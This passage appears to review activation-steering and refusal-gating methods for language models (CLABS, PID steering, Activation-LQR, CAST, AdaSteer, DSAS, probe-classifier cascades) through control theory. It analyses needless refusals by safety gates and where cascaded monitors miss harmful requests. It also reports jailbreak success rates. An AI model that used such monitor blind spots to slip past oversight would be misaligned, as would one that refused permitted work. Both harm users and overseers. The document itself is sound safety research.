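The effect can also change partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models at every token towards concepts unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability while the steering was still on. The corrected answer included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics, so the steering still had some influence.

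That model made such successful restarts in 3.8% of its responses, and four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The rate peaked at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering gave the model little to correct and strong steering made the text too incoherent to recover. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so the text itself prompts much of the correction.

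Restarts are rare, and steering towards an irrelevant concept differs from steering towards refusal. Still, the restarts are evidence against modelling steering as a constant effect per token. A model that corrects itself acts as a second controller in the loop, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that it could resist helpful as well as harmful steering.

### CLABS, a loop across tokens

The token-level controller in *Right Token, Right Time*, by Eshraghi and colleagues, is called Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), and it comes with a proof of stability for a simplified model. The steering strength is constant, and at each token CLABS performs four steps:

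1. Measure alignment. The software projects the activation onto the steering direction and expresses the result as s, the number of standard deviations above or below a typical value.
2. Compute the alignment error, E = s* − s, where s* is the target. The experiments use a target of 0.75.
3. Update a *leaky integral*, a running average of past errors that gradually forgets old ones: I = (1 − β) × (previous I) + β·E. With β = 0.2, its memory is about five tokens.
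4. Compute the firing probability, p = p₀ + κp·E + κi·I, cut off at 0 and 1, and steer the token with that probability.

The gains κp and κi are 1.0 and 0.2. Eshraghi and colleagues adjust p₀ until the gate steers a chosen share of tokens, called the budget. They do this with steering on, because steering one token makes the gate less likely to fire on later ones.

Suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current error is 0.3. If recent errors have also been about 0.3, the firing probability is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.06, or 46%. If the text was on target until this token, the integral is only 0.06 and adds about 0.01, so the probability is 41%. The gate therefore responds more to a lasting drift than to a brief dip, but with these gains the difference is small.

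The stability proof assumes a *linear steering response*:

next s = φ·s + (1 − φ)·s₀ + g·m + η

Here φ is the share of alignment that carries over, s₀ is the usual alignment without steering, m is 1 if the gate steers the token and 0 otherwise, g is the effect of steering on the next token's alignment, and η is a random disturbance that averages zero. This is nearly the scalar loop, with f = φ and k = g·κp. Writing a for φ − g·κp, the loop is stable if

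0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ g·κi < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

The condition on a prevents the response to the current error from overshooting the target. The other condition limits the response to past errors and allows a larger gain when the memory is longer. With the gains used in the experiments, this second condition permits any g below 45, so in practice the requirement is that g is no larger than φ, which means that steering one token must not raise the next token's alignment by more than φ standard deviations.

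Within this region, the average error settles at a constant value and the error's variance stays bounded. The average doesn't reach zero because the integral term gives past errors less weight over time. If φ = 0.9, g = 0.4, s₀ = 0 and p₀ = 0, the alignment falls short of the target by 0.75 without steering, by 0.15 with the proportional term alone and by 0.13 with both terms.

The proof's linear analysis applies only at tokens where p is strictly between 0 and 1, which may be a minority. With κp = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment is enough to move p from 0 to 1. If alignment under steering is roughly normal and still has a standard deviation near 1, p would be strictly between 0 and 1 at no more than about 38% of tokens. At the rest, the gate would be fully on or fully off.

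The proof also assumes that the reading is exact. Its only noise terms are the disturbance η and the gate's own coin flips, which add a variance of up to g²/4. With κp = 1, those flips can add as much variance as measurement noise with a variance of 0.25 would. The proof has no term for the gap between the projection and the behaviour that developers care about, so the text may be toxic even when the theorem shows that the toxicity reading will stay near its target.

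### The matched-budget tests

The experiments measure behaviour in the text itself, so they can detect such a gap. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity and towards expressions of fear or sadness. For each combination of model and behaviour, every gate used the same steering vector, layer and strength, and steered the same share of tokens. Separate classifiers scored the text. The gates differed only in how they chose tokens:

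- CLABS used alignment and its recent history.
- A memoryless gate steered the tokens least aligned with the target.
- One entropy gate steered tokens where next-token entropy was high, and another steered tokens where it had just risen.
- A random gate steered each token with a constant probability.

A further gate chose the tokens whose activations a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features, could reconstruct most accurately.

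The two alignment gates changed behaviour most in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, they shifted behaviour two to three times as much as the entropy gates and the random gate did. The differences shrank at larger budgets, as they must when nearly every token is steered. The actual share of tokens steered stayed within 4 percentage points of the intended share, so unequal intervention rates can't explain the result.

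The best signal in these tests was the text's alignment with the target behaviour. Entropy did no better than random selection at small budgets, and the two entropy gates fell furthest behind. These results support gates that detect the behaviour itself and count against using next-token uncertainty as a general guide to when steering is needed. The tests didn't include refusal or abstention, where uncertainty might be more relevant.

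The alignment gates also preserved the quality of the text. The researchers applied the toxicity vector to Gemma while it followed 200 ordinary instructions, steering half of the tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 with CLABS, 30.2 with random steering, and 41.2 when every token was steered. Two AI judges preferred the alignment gates' answers to the unsteered ones at every budget. On fear, however, CLABS won fewer than half of its comparisons at every budget.

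The evidence for memory is weaker than the evidence for the alignment signal. In a test on Gemma with half of the tokens steered, Eshraghi and colleagues removed parts of CLABS:

| Gate | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Leaky integral only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Responding to the current error alone achieved three quarters of the improvement over random steering. Adding memory contributed another 0.03, while the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.02 for each gate. A small benefit is expected with the default gains, because history changes the firing probability so little under them. Weak feedback could explain the poor result for the integral alone as well as delay could, because removing the proportional term also cut the total gain from 1.2 to 0.2.

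### Feedback across layers

A loop can also run through the layers while the model computes a single token. A language model has only a few dozen layers, so such a loop has little time to settle, but it starts again at every token.

PID Steering, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, adds two terms common in industrial controllers to ordinary proportional steering. An integral term sums the errors from earlier layers, which removes an offset that proportional control leaves. It can overshoot, because the accumulated sum continues to apply a correction after the error is gone. A derivative term responds to the change in error from one layer to the next and damps the overshoot. In their tests, a high integral gain with a small proportional gain gave unstable results, and adding a small derivative term restored smooth improvement.

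On Gemma 2 2B, the full PID Steering controller lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the proportional term alone. On Llama 3 8B, the full controller lowered it from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for the proportional term alone. Both gaps between the two versions are about one standard deviation across ten runs. PID Steering computes its corrections in advance, like the proportional steering it extends, so it is still fixed steering at runtime.

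*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses the actual activation instead. Its method, Activation-LQR, approximates each layer by a linear function and works backwards from the last layer to find the correction at each layer that best balances reaching the target against keeping the intervention small. The correction is proportional to the gap between a target and the activation's current projection on the feature direction. The linear approximation is only partly accurate. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the linear functions for different prompts scored about 0.8 in Gemma's early and late layers, but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts about the same concept.

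Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that reads the actual activation. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| PID Steering, computed in advance | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID controller using the actual activation | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

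Reading the actual activation made a large difference on Qwen, where the precomputed corrections failed, but little difference on two other models. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the two PID methods also define their targets differently. Activation-LQR and the PID controller above it in the table both use feedback and have the same target, so the gap between them comes from planning across layers.

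Steering sometimes made the models worse in other ways. Activation-LQR lowered Gemma's toxicity but raised its perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26, whereas with PID Steering its perplexity was 8.20. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-32B towards truthfulness, its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55% to 85%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 83% to 75%.

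Neither method models measurement noise. Nguyen and colleagues set the measured output equal to the state, and their disturbance term represents differences between prompts. In Activation-LQR, the error term represents the inaccuracy of the linear approximation. Activation-LQR has no estimator, so Doyle's counterexample doesn't apply to it directly, but the method's accuracy still depends on the feature direction. If the projection onto that direction is a poor measure of how toxic the text will be, a better controller will move the activation more precisely to the wrong place.

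A fixed target causes a related problem for refusal. Activation-LQR pushes harder the further an activation is from the target, but it doesn't determine whether the request calls for that target. With a target typical of refusals, Activation-LQR would push harmless requests hardest, because they start furthest away. A refusal controller therefore also needs a detector to choose the target, and the detector's errors enter the feedback loop through that choice.

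Some controllers measure their error outside the model. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes steering for models that control robots. To influence height, for example, the controller compares the current height with a target of twice the starting height and adjusts its steering at each time step. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate classifier that scores the text written so far. Its scores would arrive later than a projection and might be noisier, but steering could change them only by changing the text.

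## Interventions that change what can be learned

When a gate makes a model refuse a request, it also removes the evidence that would show whether the refusal was right. Refusal is therefore an example of the dual effect, in which an action both affects a system and reveals how it behaves. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) credits the idea to the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum. A controller can learn about the system as a by-product of ordinary control or by planning its actions to do so.

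Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected loss from an action into three terms. The first is the loss if there were no uncertainty. The second, *caution*, is the loss from uncertainty that the action can't reduce but can make more damaging, as in Brainard's rule. The third, *probing*, is the loss from uncertainty that will remain at later decisions, which the action can reduce. Caution usually favours a weaker action, while probing usually favours a stronger one.

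### A worse first step that pays off

One of Bar-Shalom and Tse's examples has only two steps. A controller tries to keep a number x near zero:

next x = 0.7x + b·u + 3.5 + noise

Here u is the controller's push and b is its effect, which is constant but unknown, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The noise has a variance of 0.2, and x starts at 0. The loss at each step is ½(x² + 0.2u²), where x is measured after the push.

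Because b averages zero, a push is as likely to do harm as good, so certainty equivalence and Brainard's rule both give a first push of zero. A push of zero reveals nothing about b, so the second push is also zero and x rises to about 6. A first push of 1.67 changes x by 1.67b, so the controller can estimate b from the result and choose the right direction for its second push.

| | No first push | First push of 1.67 |
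|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the first step | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Variance of b before the second push | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Expected cost of the second step | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| Total | 24.1 | 17.6 |

The totals are averages over 10,000 simulated runs, and the other figures follow from the formula. Pushing worsens the first step by about 1 and improves the second by about 7.5, so a developer who evaluated only the first step would choose the wrong policy.

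Gains this large were unusual. Bar-Shalom and Tse tried seven versions of the problem, and in five of them a cautious controller that did not plan for future learning came within 0.5% of the lowest cost, because it already pushed hard enough to provide information about b. In the version above, that controller never pushed, and its cost was 37% higher than the best policy's. Deliberate probing therefore matters most when ordinary operation produces no information.

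A steering vector that backfires on half of requests also has a mean effect of zero. Trying it out would help only if its effect had a consistent direction within some recognisable kind of request. Otherwise, developers could not use a trial on one request to predict its effect on the next.

### When caution stops the learning

A cautious controller can weaken its own action until it no longer learns. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark, describes this *turn-off* problem as a loop in which uncertainty about the action's effect makes the controller act less, weaker action produces less information, and the uncertainty grows. The name dates back at least to Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) compares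 a cautious controller with a probing one on a simplified model of helicopter vibration.

The controller is most likely to turn itself off when the effect of its pushes keeps changing. Suppose the system always needs a change of 1, the estimated average effect stays at 1, and the controller observes each result with a noise variance of 1. Brainard's rule sets the strength of each push to 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the effect. If V starts at 0.5 and drift adds 1.5 to it between pushes, the first four strengths are 0.67, 0.34, 0.25 and 0.20, and later ones keep falling towards zero. A push chosen by this rule always lowers V by less than 1, so a drift of 1 or more per step eventually shuts the controller down. With a drift of 0.5, the strength levels off at about 0.23.

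Drift in a gated model could come from model updates or new kinds of users. If developers reduced the steering strength whenever its effect became uncertain, they would gradually lose the data they need to raise it again.

### Certainty equivalence and the dual effect

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, studied control problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and any kind of measurement. They argued that certainty equivalence holds in these problems for every choice of cost weights if and only if actions have no dual effect, meaning that past actions do not influence the variance of the estimation error.

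Derpich and Yüksel (2022) showed in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that half of this theorem is false, because certainty equivalence can hold even when actions have a dual effect. When the best estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero whatever the penalty on acting, and zero may also be the action that leaves the least uncertainty. Bar-Shalom and Tse had reasoned that the certainty-equivalent action could not also be the best one for reducing later uncertainty at every penalty, since the certainty-equivalent action changes with the penalty and an action's influence on later uncertainty does not.

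In their counterexample, a number starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the controller must decide whether to push it before getting any reading. Noise then adds 1 to the variance, and the next reading shows only whether the number is positive or negative. If the controller doesn't push, the two signs are equally likely, and learning the sign reduces the variance from 2 to 0.73. If a push adds 2 to the number, it is already likely to be positive, so learning the sign reduces the variance only to 1.41 on average. The push therefore affects what the controller learns, but not pushing is best for both control and learning.

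The other half of the theorem, that certainty equivalence holds if there is no dual effect, is still true. Derpich and Yüksel also prove certainty equivalence under a weaker condition, that the error variance is the same across a set of policies that includes the best one and the certainty-equivalent one. A sensor that becomes noisy outside its normal range doesn't violate this condition if no policy in that set takes the system there.

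An intervention has a dual effect when it changes both the model's behavior and what can be learned from observing it. If steering shifts the gate's readings by a known amount, and the gate subtracts that shift, the remaining error is the same with or without steering. The gate then has no reason to steer just to gain information. Refusal is an extreme case of a dual effect, because it leaves no outcome to observe.

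### What a refusal hides

A bank learns whether people repay loans only by lending to them. This is an example of the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a decision-maker who faces a stream of indistinguishable cases and learns the success rate only by accepting some of them. Once the decision-maker stops accepting cases, the estimate never changes, even if it came from a run of bad luck. If later cases count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates.

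A refusal gate can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it refuses questions about the history of safe-cracking because they resemble requests for help with burglary. Developers never see the harmless answers that would expose the mistake. User reports or later reviews are more likely to reveal dangerous answers that the gate let through. If developers correct only the errors they see, they will keep moving the threshold towards more refusals.

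Retraining on the observed cases can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example. In lending terms, there are two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay, but the lender's model rejects the larger group, which is 90% of applicants. Retraining on repayments from the other 10% raises the weight on group membership to its maximum, whereas complete data would reduce it to zero. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that data collected under a fixed cut-off may not be enough to correct that cut-off, and recommends decision rules with some randomness. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out that the randomness has to reach the rejected cases, since varying the treatment of cases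 that already pass doesn't help.

A bank can't observe whether a loan it never made would have been repaid, but developers can have the unsteered model write the refused answer without sending it to the user, and then grade it. This shows whether the answer would have contained dangerous instructions. It doesn't show whether the user intended harm, though sending the answer usually wouldn't show that either.

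### Recovering the missing outcomes

The safest remedy is to test the gate offline on requests that experts have labelled. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The overall false alarm rate therefore depends on the mix of requests, which may be different in real use than in the test set. Tests can also miss whole categories of failure. For example, a linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks in very long ones, which a test on short prompts alone would not have shown.

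*Shadow scoring* tests a new gate on the real mix of requests. Developers run the gate on live traffic without letting it intervene, then review the answers it would have blocked. The new gate provides no protection during the trial, and developers still have no answers to review for requests that an existing gate refuses.

Randomization deals with that gap. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe uses it to evaluate fraud detection, and illustrates the method with invented figures. Suppose a model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and Stripe lets a random 5% of the flagged ones through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 flagged payments, so about 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent. Stripe also finds 10,000 frauds among the payments that the model didn't flag. So about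 80% of the model's flags are correct, and it catches about 89% of fraud. Stripe couldn't estimate either figure without the random sample.

This lets through 4,000 frauds that Stripe could have blocked. Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the outcome is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores. A company could also set a monthly budget for these losses.

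Developers could similarly weaken steering on randomly chosen low-stakes requests, such as trivia questions that a gate makes the model decline. About 400 randomly chosen answers would be enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within 5 percentage points.

### Is it acceptable to experiment on live users?

Weakening a safeguard for randomly chosen users is hard to defend when the stakes are high. The users haven't agreed to it, nobody can take back a dangerous answer, and that answer may harm other people. Defenders of randomization can reply that a fixed gate also harms users by refusing requests needlessly, and that nobody measures this harm. That is a good reason to collect evidence, though it doesn't justify every method.

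Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a kind of request the gate refuses is harmless, and that 50 trial answers would be enough to find out. If the requests are harmless, opening the gate will prevent 10,000 needless refusals, so the trial prevents an expected 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000. It also produces an expected 0.8 × 50 = 40 bad answers, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does less harm than 50 needless refusals. A wrong date in a history answer probably meets that condition, but instructions for making a weapon do not.

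In Wei's analysis, if all future cases count equally, the best policy always accepts some cases, whatever the evidence so far. This result concerns the average over an endless future, which no limited number of failures can change, so it doesn't justify experimenting when a single answer could be catastrophic.

Developers can reduce the danger by randomly steering some requests more strongly than the gate requires and none more weakly. This shows how behaviour responds to steering strength, but it causes some extra refusals and doesn't reveal which existing refusals are unnecessary.

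Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that needs no randomization. Developers set upper and lower bounds on the probability of each unseen outcome, then train the model to do well in the worst case within those bounds. This limits how far the model can be from one trained on complete data, and narrower bounds tighten the limit. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. When the bounds are wide, it discourages confident predictions about unobserved cases.

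### Measuring again before intervening

A doubtful reading can also trigger a better measurement instead of an intervention. A false alarm then uses some extra computing time, and the user may never notice it. Developers can set the first threshold low enough to catch most harmful requests without causing many needless refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a *cascade* of this kind at Anthropic, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores Claude's activations throughout every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines both the prompt and the answer. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

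Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so refusing whenever the probe fired would have caused about 110 times as many refusals. Developers using the probe alone would have to raise its threshold and would then miss more attacks.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Compute is relative to the oldest system, and the last column shows how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found.

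| System | Relative compute | Live requests refused | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

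In the first cascade, the small classifier ran on everything and accounted for about 77% of the compute. A probe saves most of that compute by reusing activations the model has already computed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of about 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations. The oldest system in the table refused only 0.073% of requests, and the drop from that system is just under a third. Replacing the small classifier with a probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. These percentages count every refusal, including any that were justified, so they only approximate the rate of false refusals.

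The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the oldest system's rate they would have found three or four.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Using Flash more often than the best rate increased the error. This design saves compute on clear cases, but it doesn't recheck false alarms with high probe scores, whereas Anthropic's design checks every flag.

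Neither design checks the requests that the probe lets through. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip for running language models, notes that a cascade's stronger classifier receives only the requests that the low-compute screen flags. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only some patients receive the definitive test. Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and the classifier confirms 95% of those. The classifier's measured catch rate would be 95%, but the cascade would catch only 85.5% of all harmful requests.

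Developers can measure this gap by sending a random sample of unflagged exchanges to the classifier. At Anthropic's escalation rate, sampling 0.5% of them would add less than a tenth to the classifier's workload. This form of probing uses compute but doesn't weaken any user's protection. However, the sample may need to be very large. If one unflagged exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a million checks would find about ten at most. Sampling also can't reveal errors that the probe and the classifier share. Some shared errors are likely, because in their experiments Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on labels from another classifier. Still, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

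## Setting refusal strength by type of request

Live experiments are too risky for severe requests, so developers usually tune steering strengths offline and have the gate select one by request type. Control engineers call this *gain scheduling*, in which a controller switches or interpolates between pre-tuned settings according to a measured operating condition.

### Scheduling an autopilot

An autopilot can hold an aircraft's nose at a chosen angle by moving the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The elevator's force grows with the square of the airspeed, so moving it one degree turns the nose four times as hard at 200 metres per second as at 100. The autopilot's gain sets how far the elevator moves for each degree of error in the nose angle. A gain that works at 100 is four times too high at 200 and could make the nose swing up and down. Engineers therefore tune the gain at several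 speeds, say 2.0 at 100 and 0.5 at 200, and the autopilot interpolates between them. At 150, linear interpolation gives 1.25 but the right value is 0.89, so this table needs more entries.

The measured condition, here airspeed, is the *scheduling variable*. Shamma and Athans (1990), in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Nonlinear Plants*, turned two rules of thumb about it into formal conditions: it should capture whatever makes the system behave differently, and it should change slowly.

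Airspeed alone doesn't determine how much effect the elevator has. At high altitude, where the air is a quarter as dense, the elevator has the same effect at 200 metres per second as it has at 100 near the ground. A table based only on speed would set the gain there at a quarter of the right value. Dynamic pressure, half the air density times the square of the speed, accounts for both density and speed.

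Slow change matters because designers tune each setting as if the operating condition were constant. Rugh and Shamma explain in their survey *Research on Gain Scheduling* (2000) that good behaviour at every setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour while the condition is changing. For example, a system might have two deviations, p and q, that should both stay near zero. Under setting A, the next p is 0.5p + 2q and the next q is 0.5q. Setting B swaps the roles of p and q. Under either setting alone, both deviations shrink towards zero. They grow about 4.5-fold every two steps if the controller alternates between A and B at every step, but shrink towards zero if it holds each setting for at least five steps.

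### Chattering near a threshold

An on/off gate can switch rapidly when its readings are close to the threshold, a problem engineers call *chattering*. Suppose a gate reads every token, the readings average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their errors are independent. With a single threshold at 0.5, the gate changes its setting at about half the tokens, or about 100 times in a 200-token answer.

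*Hysteresis* prevents most of this switching by using two thresholds. If the gate opens above 0.6 and closes only below 0.4, it switches about five times in 200 tokens. A *minimum dwell time* limits how often the gate can switch. If it must hold each setting for 20 tokens, it can switch at most ten times. Both remedies slow the response to a real change. Hysteresis also makes the strength depend on history, because a reading of 0.5 leaves the gate as it was.

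A request-level safety gate is a schedule that uses the harm reading instead of airspeed. It applies one constant push for the whole answer, so it can't chatter within an answer, and its scheduling variable stays fixed while the model writes. But an early misreading also lasts for the whole answer. The gate's success therefore depends mainly on the other condition, that the reading distinguishes requests that need different strengths.

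### CAST

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced an on/off schedule called CAST. It works in four steps:

1. Build a steering vector. The researchers paired 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, then found the main direction along which the activations for the two kinds of opening differ.
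2. Build a *condition vector* in the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and as many harmless instructions, averaging over all the tokens of each prompt.
3. Measure how closely the activation at a chosen layer aligns with the condition vector.
4. If the similarity passes a threshold, add the steering vector at full strength for the rest of the answer. Otherwise, do nothing.

A grid search chooses the layer and the threshold, and also whether the gate opens above the threshold or below it. Apart from a squashing function that Lee and colleagues apply in practice, the similarity is

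|h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

where h is the activation and c is the condition vector. Because of the absolute value, an activation that points away from the condition vector can score as high as one that points along it.

If the gate stays shut, a benign request gets the same answer it would get without steering. In one example, ungated refusal steering made a small Qwen model decline to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model answered, although it wrongly gave the European Union as the first country. Developers can also combine conditions, or reverse one to make a model refuse everything except legal questions.

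### AdaSteer

AdaSteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, is a graded schedule with two variables. It reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and computes two positions:

- The *refusal position* comes from contrasting harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. The further a prompt lies from refusal, the harder AdaSteer pushes towards refusing.
- The *harmfulness position* comes from contrasting harmless and harmful prompts, all of which the model answered. The more harmless a prompt looks, the harder AdaSteer pushes towards complying.

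Each strength is a linear function of the corresponding position, with upper and lower limits. AdaSteer applies both pushes at every layer and token. It reads the two positions at different layers, chosen because benign and harmful prompts were easiest to tell apart there.

Like the autopilot, AdaSteer needs a second measurement, because the refusal position alone would be a poor scheduling variable. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary prompts that the model answered averaged −51 on this scale, while one type of jailbreak averaged −26. The ordinary prompts were further from refusal, so a gate based on this position alone would push them harder towards it. The harmfulness position separates jailbreaks from benign prompts. All seven types of jailbreak averaged below −12, and the benign test sets averaged between 6 and 18. When Zhao and colleagues removed the push towards compliance, the share of safe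 but suspicious-sounding prompts that Llama fully answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%.

Zhao and colleagues compared both gates with Jailbreak Antidote, which steers at a constant strength. All results in the table are percentages. The first results column covers seven kinds of jailbreak. The last shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's on ordinary instructions, where 50% means no change.

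| Model | Method | Jailbreaks not refused | Safe prompts not fully answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 55.4 | 5.6 | 50.0 |
| | Fixed | 23.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 |
| | CAST | 36.6 | 5.0 | 37.7 |
| | AdaSteer | 8.1 | 2.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsteered | 58.6 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| | Fixed | 30.4 | 6.9 | 42.9 |
| | CAST | 58.0 | 4.4 | 47.9 |
| | AdaSteer | 8.3 | 8.9 | 48.4 |
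| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 69.7 | 13.8 | 50.0 |
| | Fixed | 58.4 | 16.7 | 47.3 |
| | CAST | 65.9 | 18.1 | 50.3 |
| | AdaSteer | 14.1 | 7.2 | 48.3 |

(Two averages printed in the paper, for unsteered Llama's jailbreaks and for fixed steering's safe prompts on Qwen, don't match the individual test results. The table uses averages of the individual results.)

CAST stopped fewer attacks than fixed steering on all three models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CAST's condition vector, which separates plainly worded harmful prompts from benign ones but works less well on jailbreaks, because they imitate benign prompts. AdaSteer stopped far more attacks than fixed steering on all three models. It caused fewer needless refusals on two of them but more on Qwen.

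These results don't show how much of AdaSteer's advantage comes from adapting the strength, because Jailbreak Antidote uses a different steering vector and AdaSteer's ablations remove or replace a vector but never hold the strengths constant. The judge counted every answer without an explicit refusal as a successful attack, even though a garbled reply to a coded prompt may be useless to the attacker.

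### DSAS and MERA

DSAS is the token-by-token sigmoid gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. The gate value at each layer is the output of a classifier trained on the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The researchers used whole sentences because they had no labels showing which tokens made a sentence toxic.

Benign text should therefore receive little steering. To demonstrate this without offensive examples, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. The model was then given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. Under two kinds of fixed steering, it began writing code. With the gate, it continued the story, even though the maximum steering strength was twice as high.

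*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström et al., 2025) introduces MERA, which corrects activations using a classifier's boundary between wanted and unwanted ones. The correction is proportional to the activation's distance from this boundary, less a margin that the developers calibrate on held-out data. If calibration finds no correction that can be made with confidence, MERA doesn't steer. This is close to the policy that follows from Good's theorem, since doing nothing always remains an option.

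Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared these gates on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. The table gives the resulting toxicity in percent. It includes two kinds of fixed steering: CAA, which adds the difference between average activations, and ITI, which, like MERA, pushes activations away from a classifier's boundary.

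| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Fixed ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

DSAS reduced toxicity more than fixed steering in every pairing, including three that use another steering method and are not shown in the table. This is stronger evidence for gating than the AdaSteer comparison, because both sides of each pair use the same steering method, each at its best strength within the same limits. MERA also did better than ITI, its closest fixed equivalent. The DSAS experiment did not measure jailbreak success or needless refusals, so it supports gating to reduce toxicity more directly than gating for refusal.

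CAST did better than fixed CAA on both Qwen models but much worse on Gemma. Its gate rarely opened on Gemma, so raising the steering strength had little effect and general knowledge was almost unchanged.

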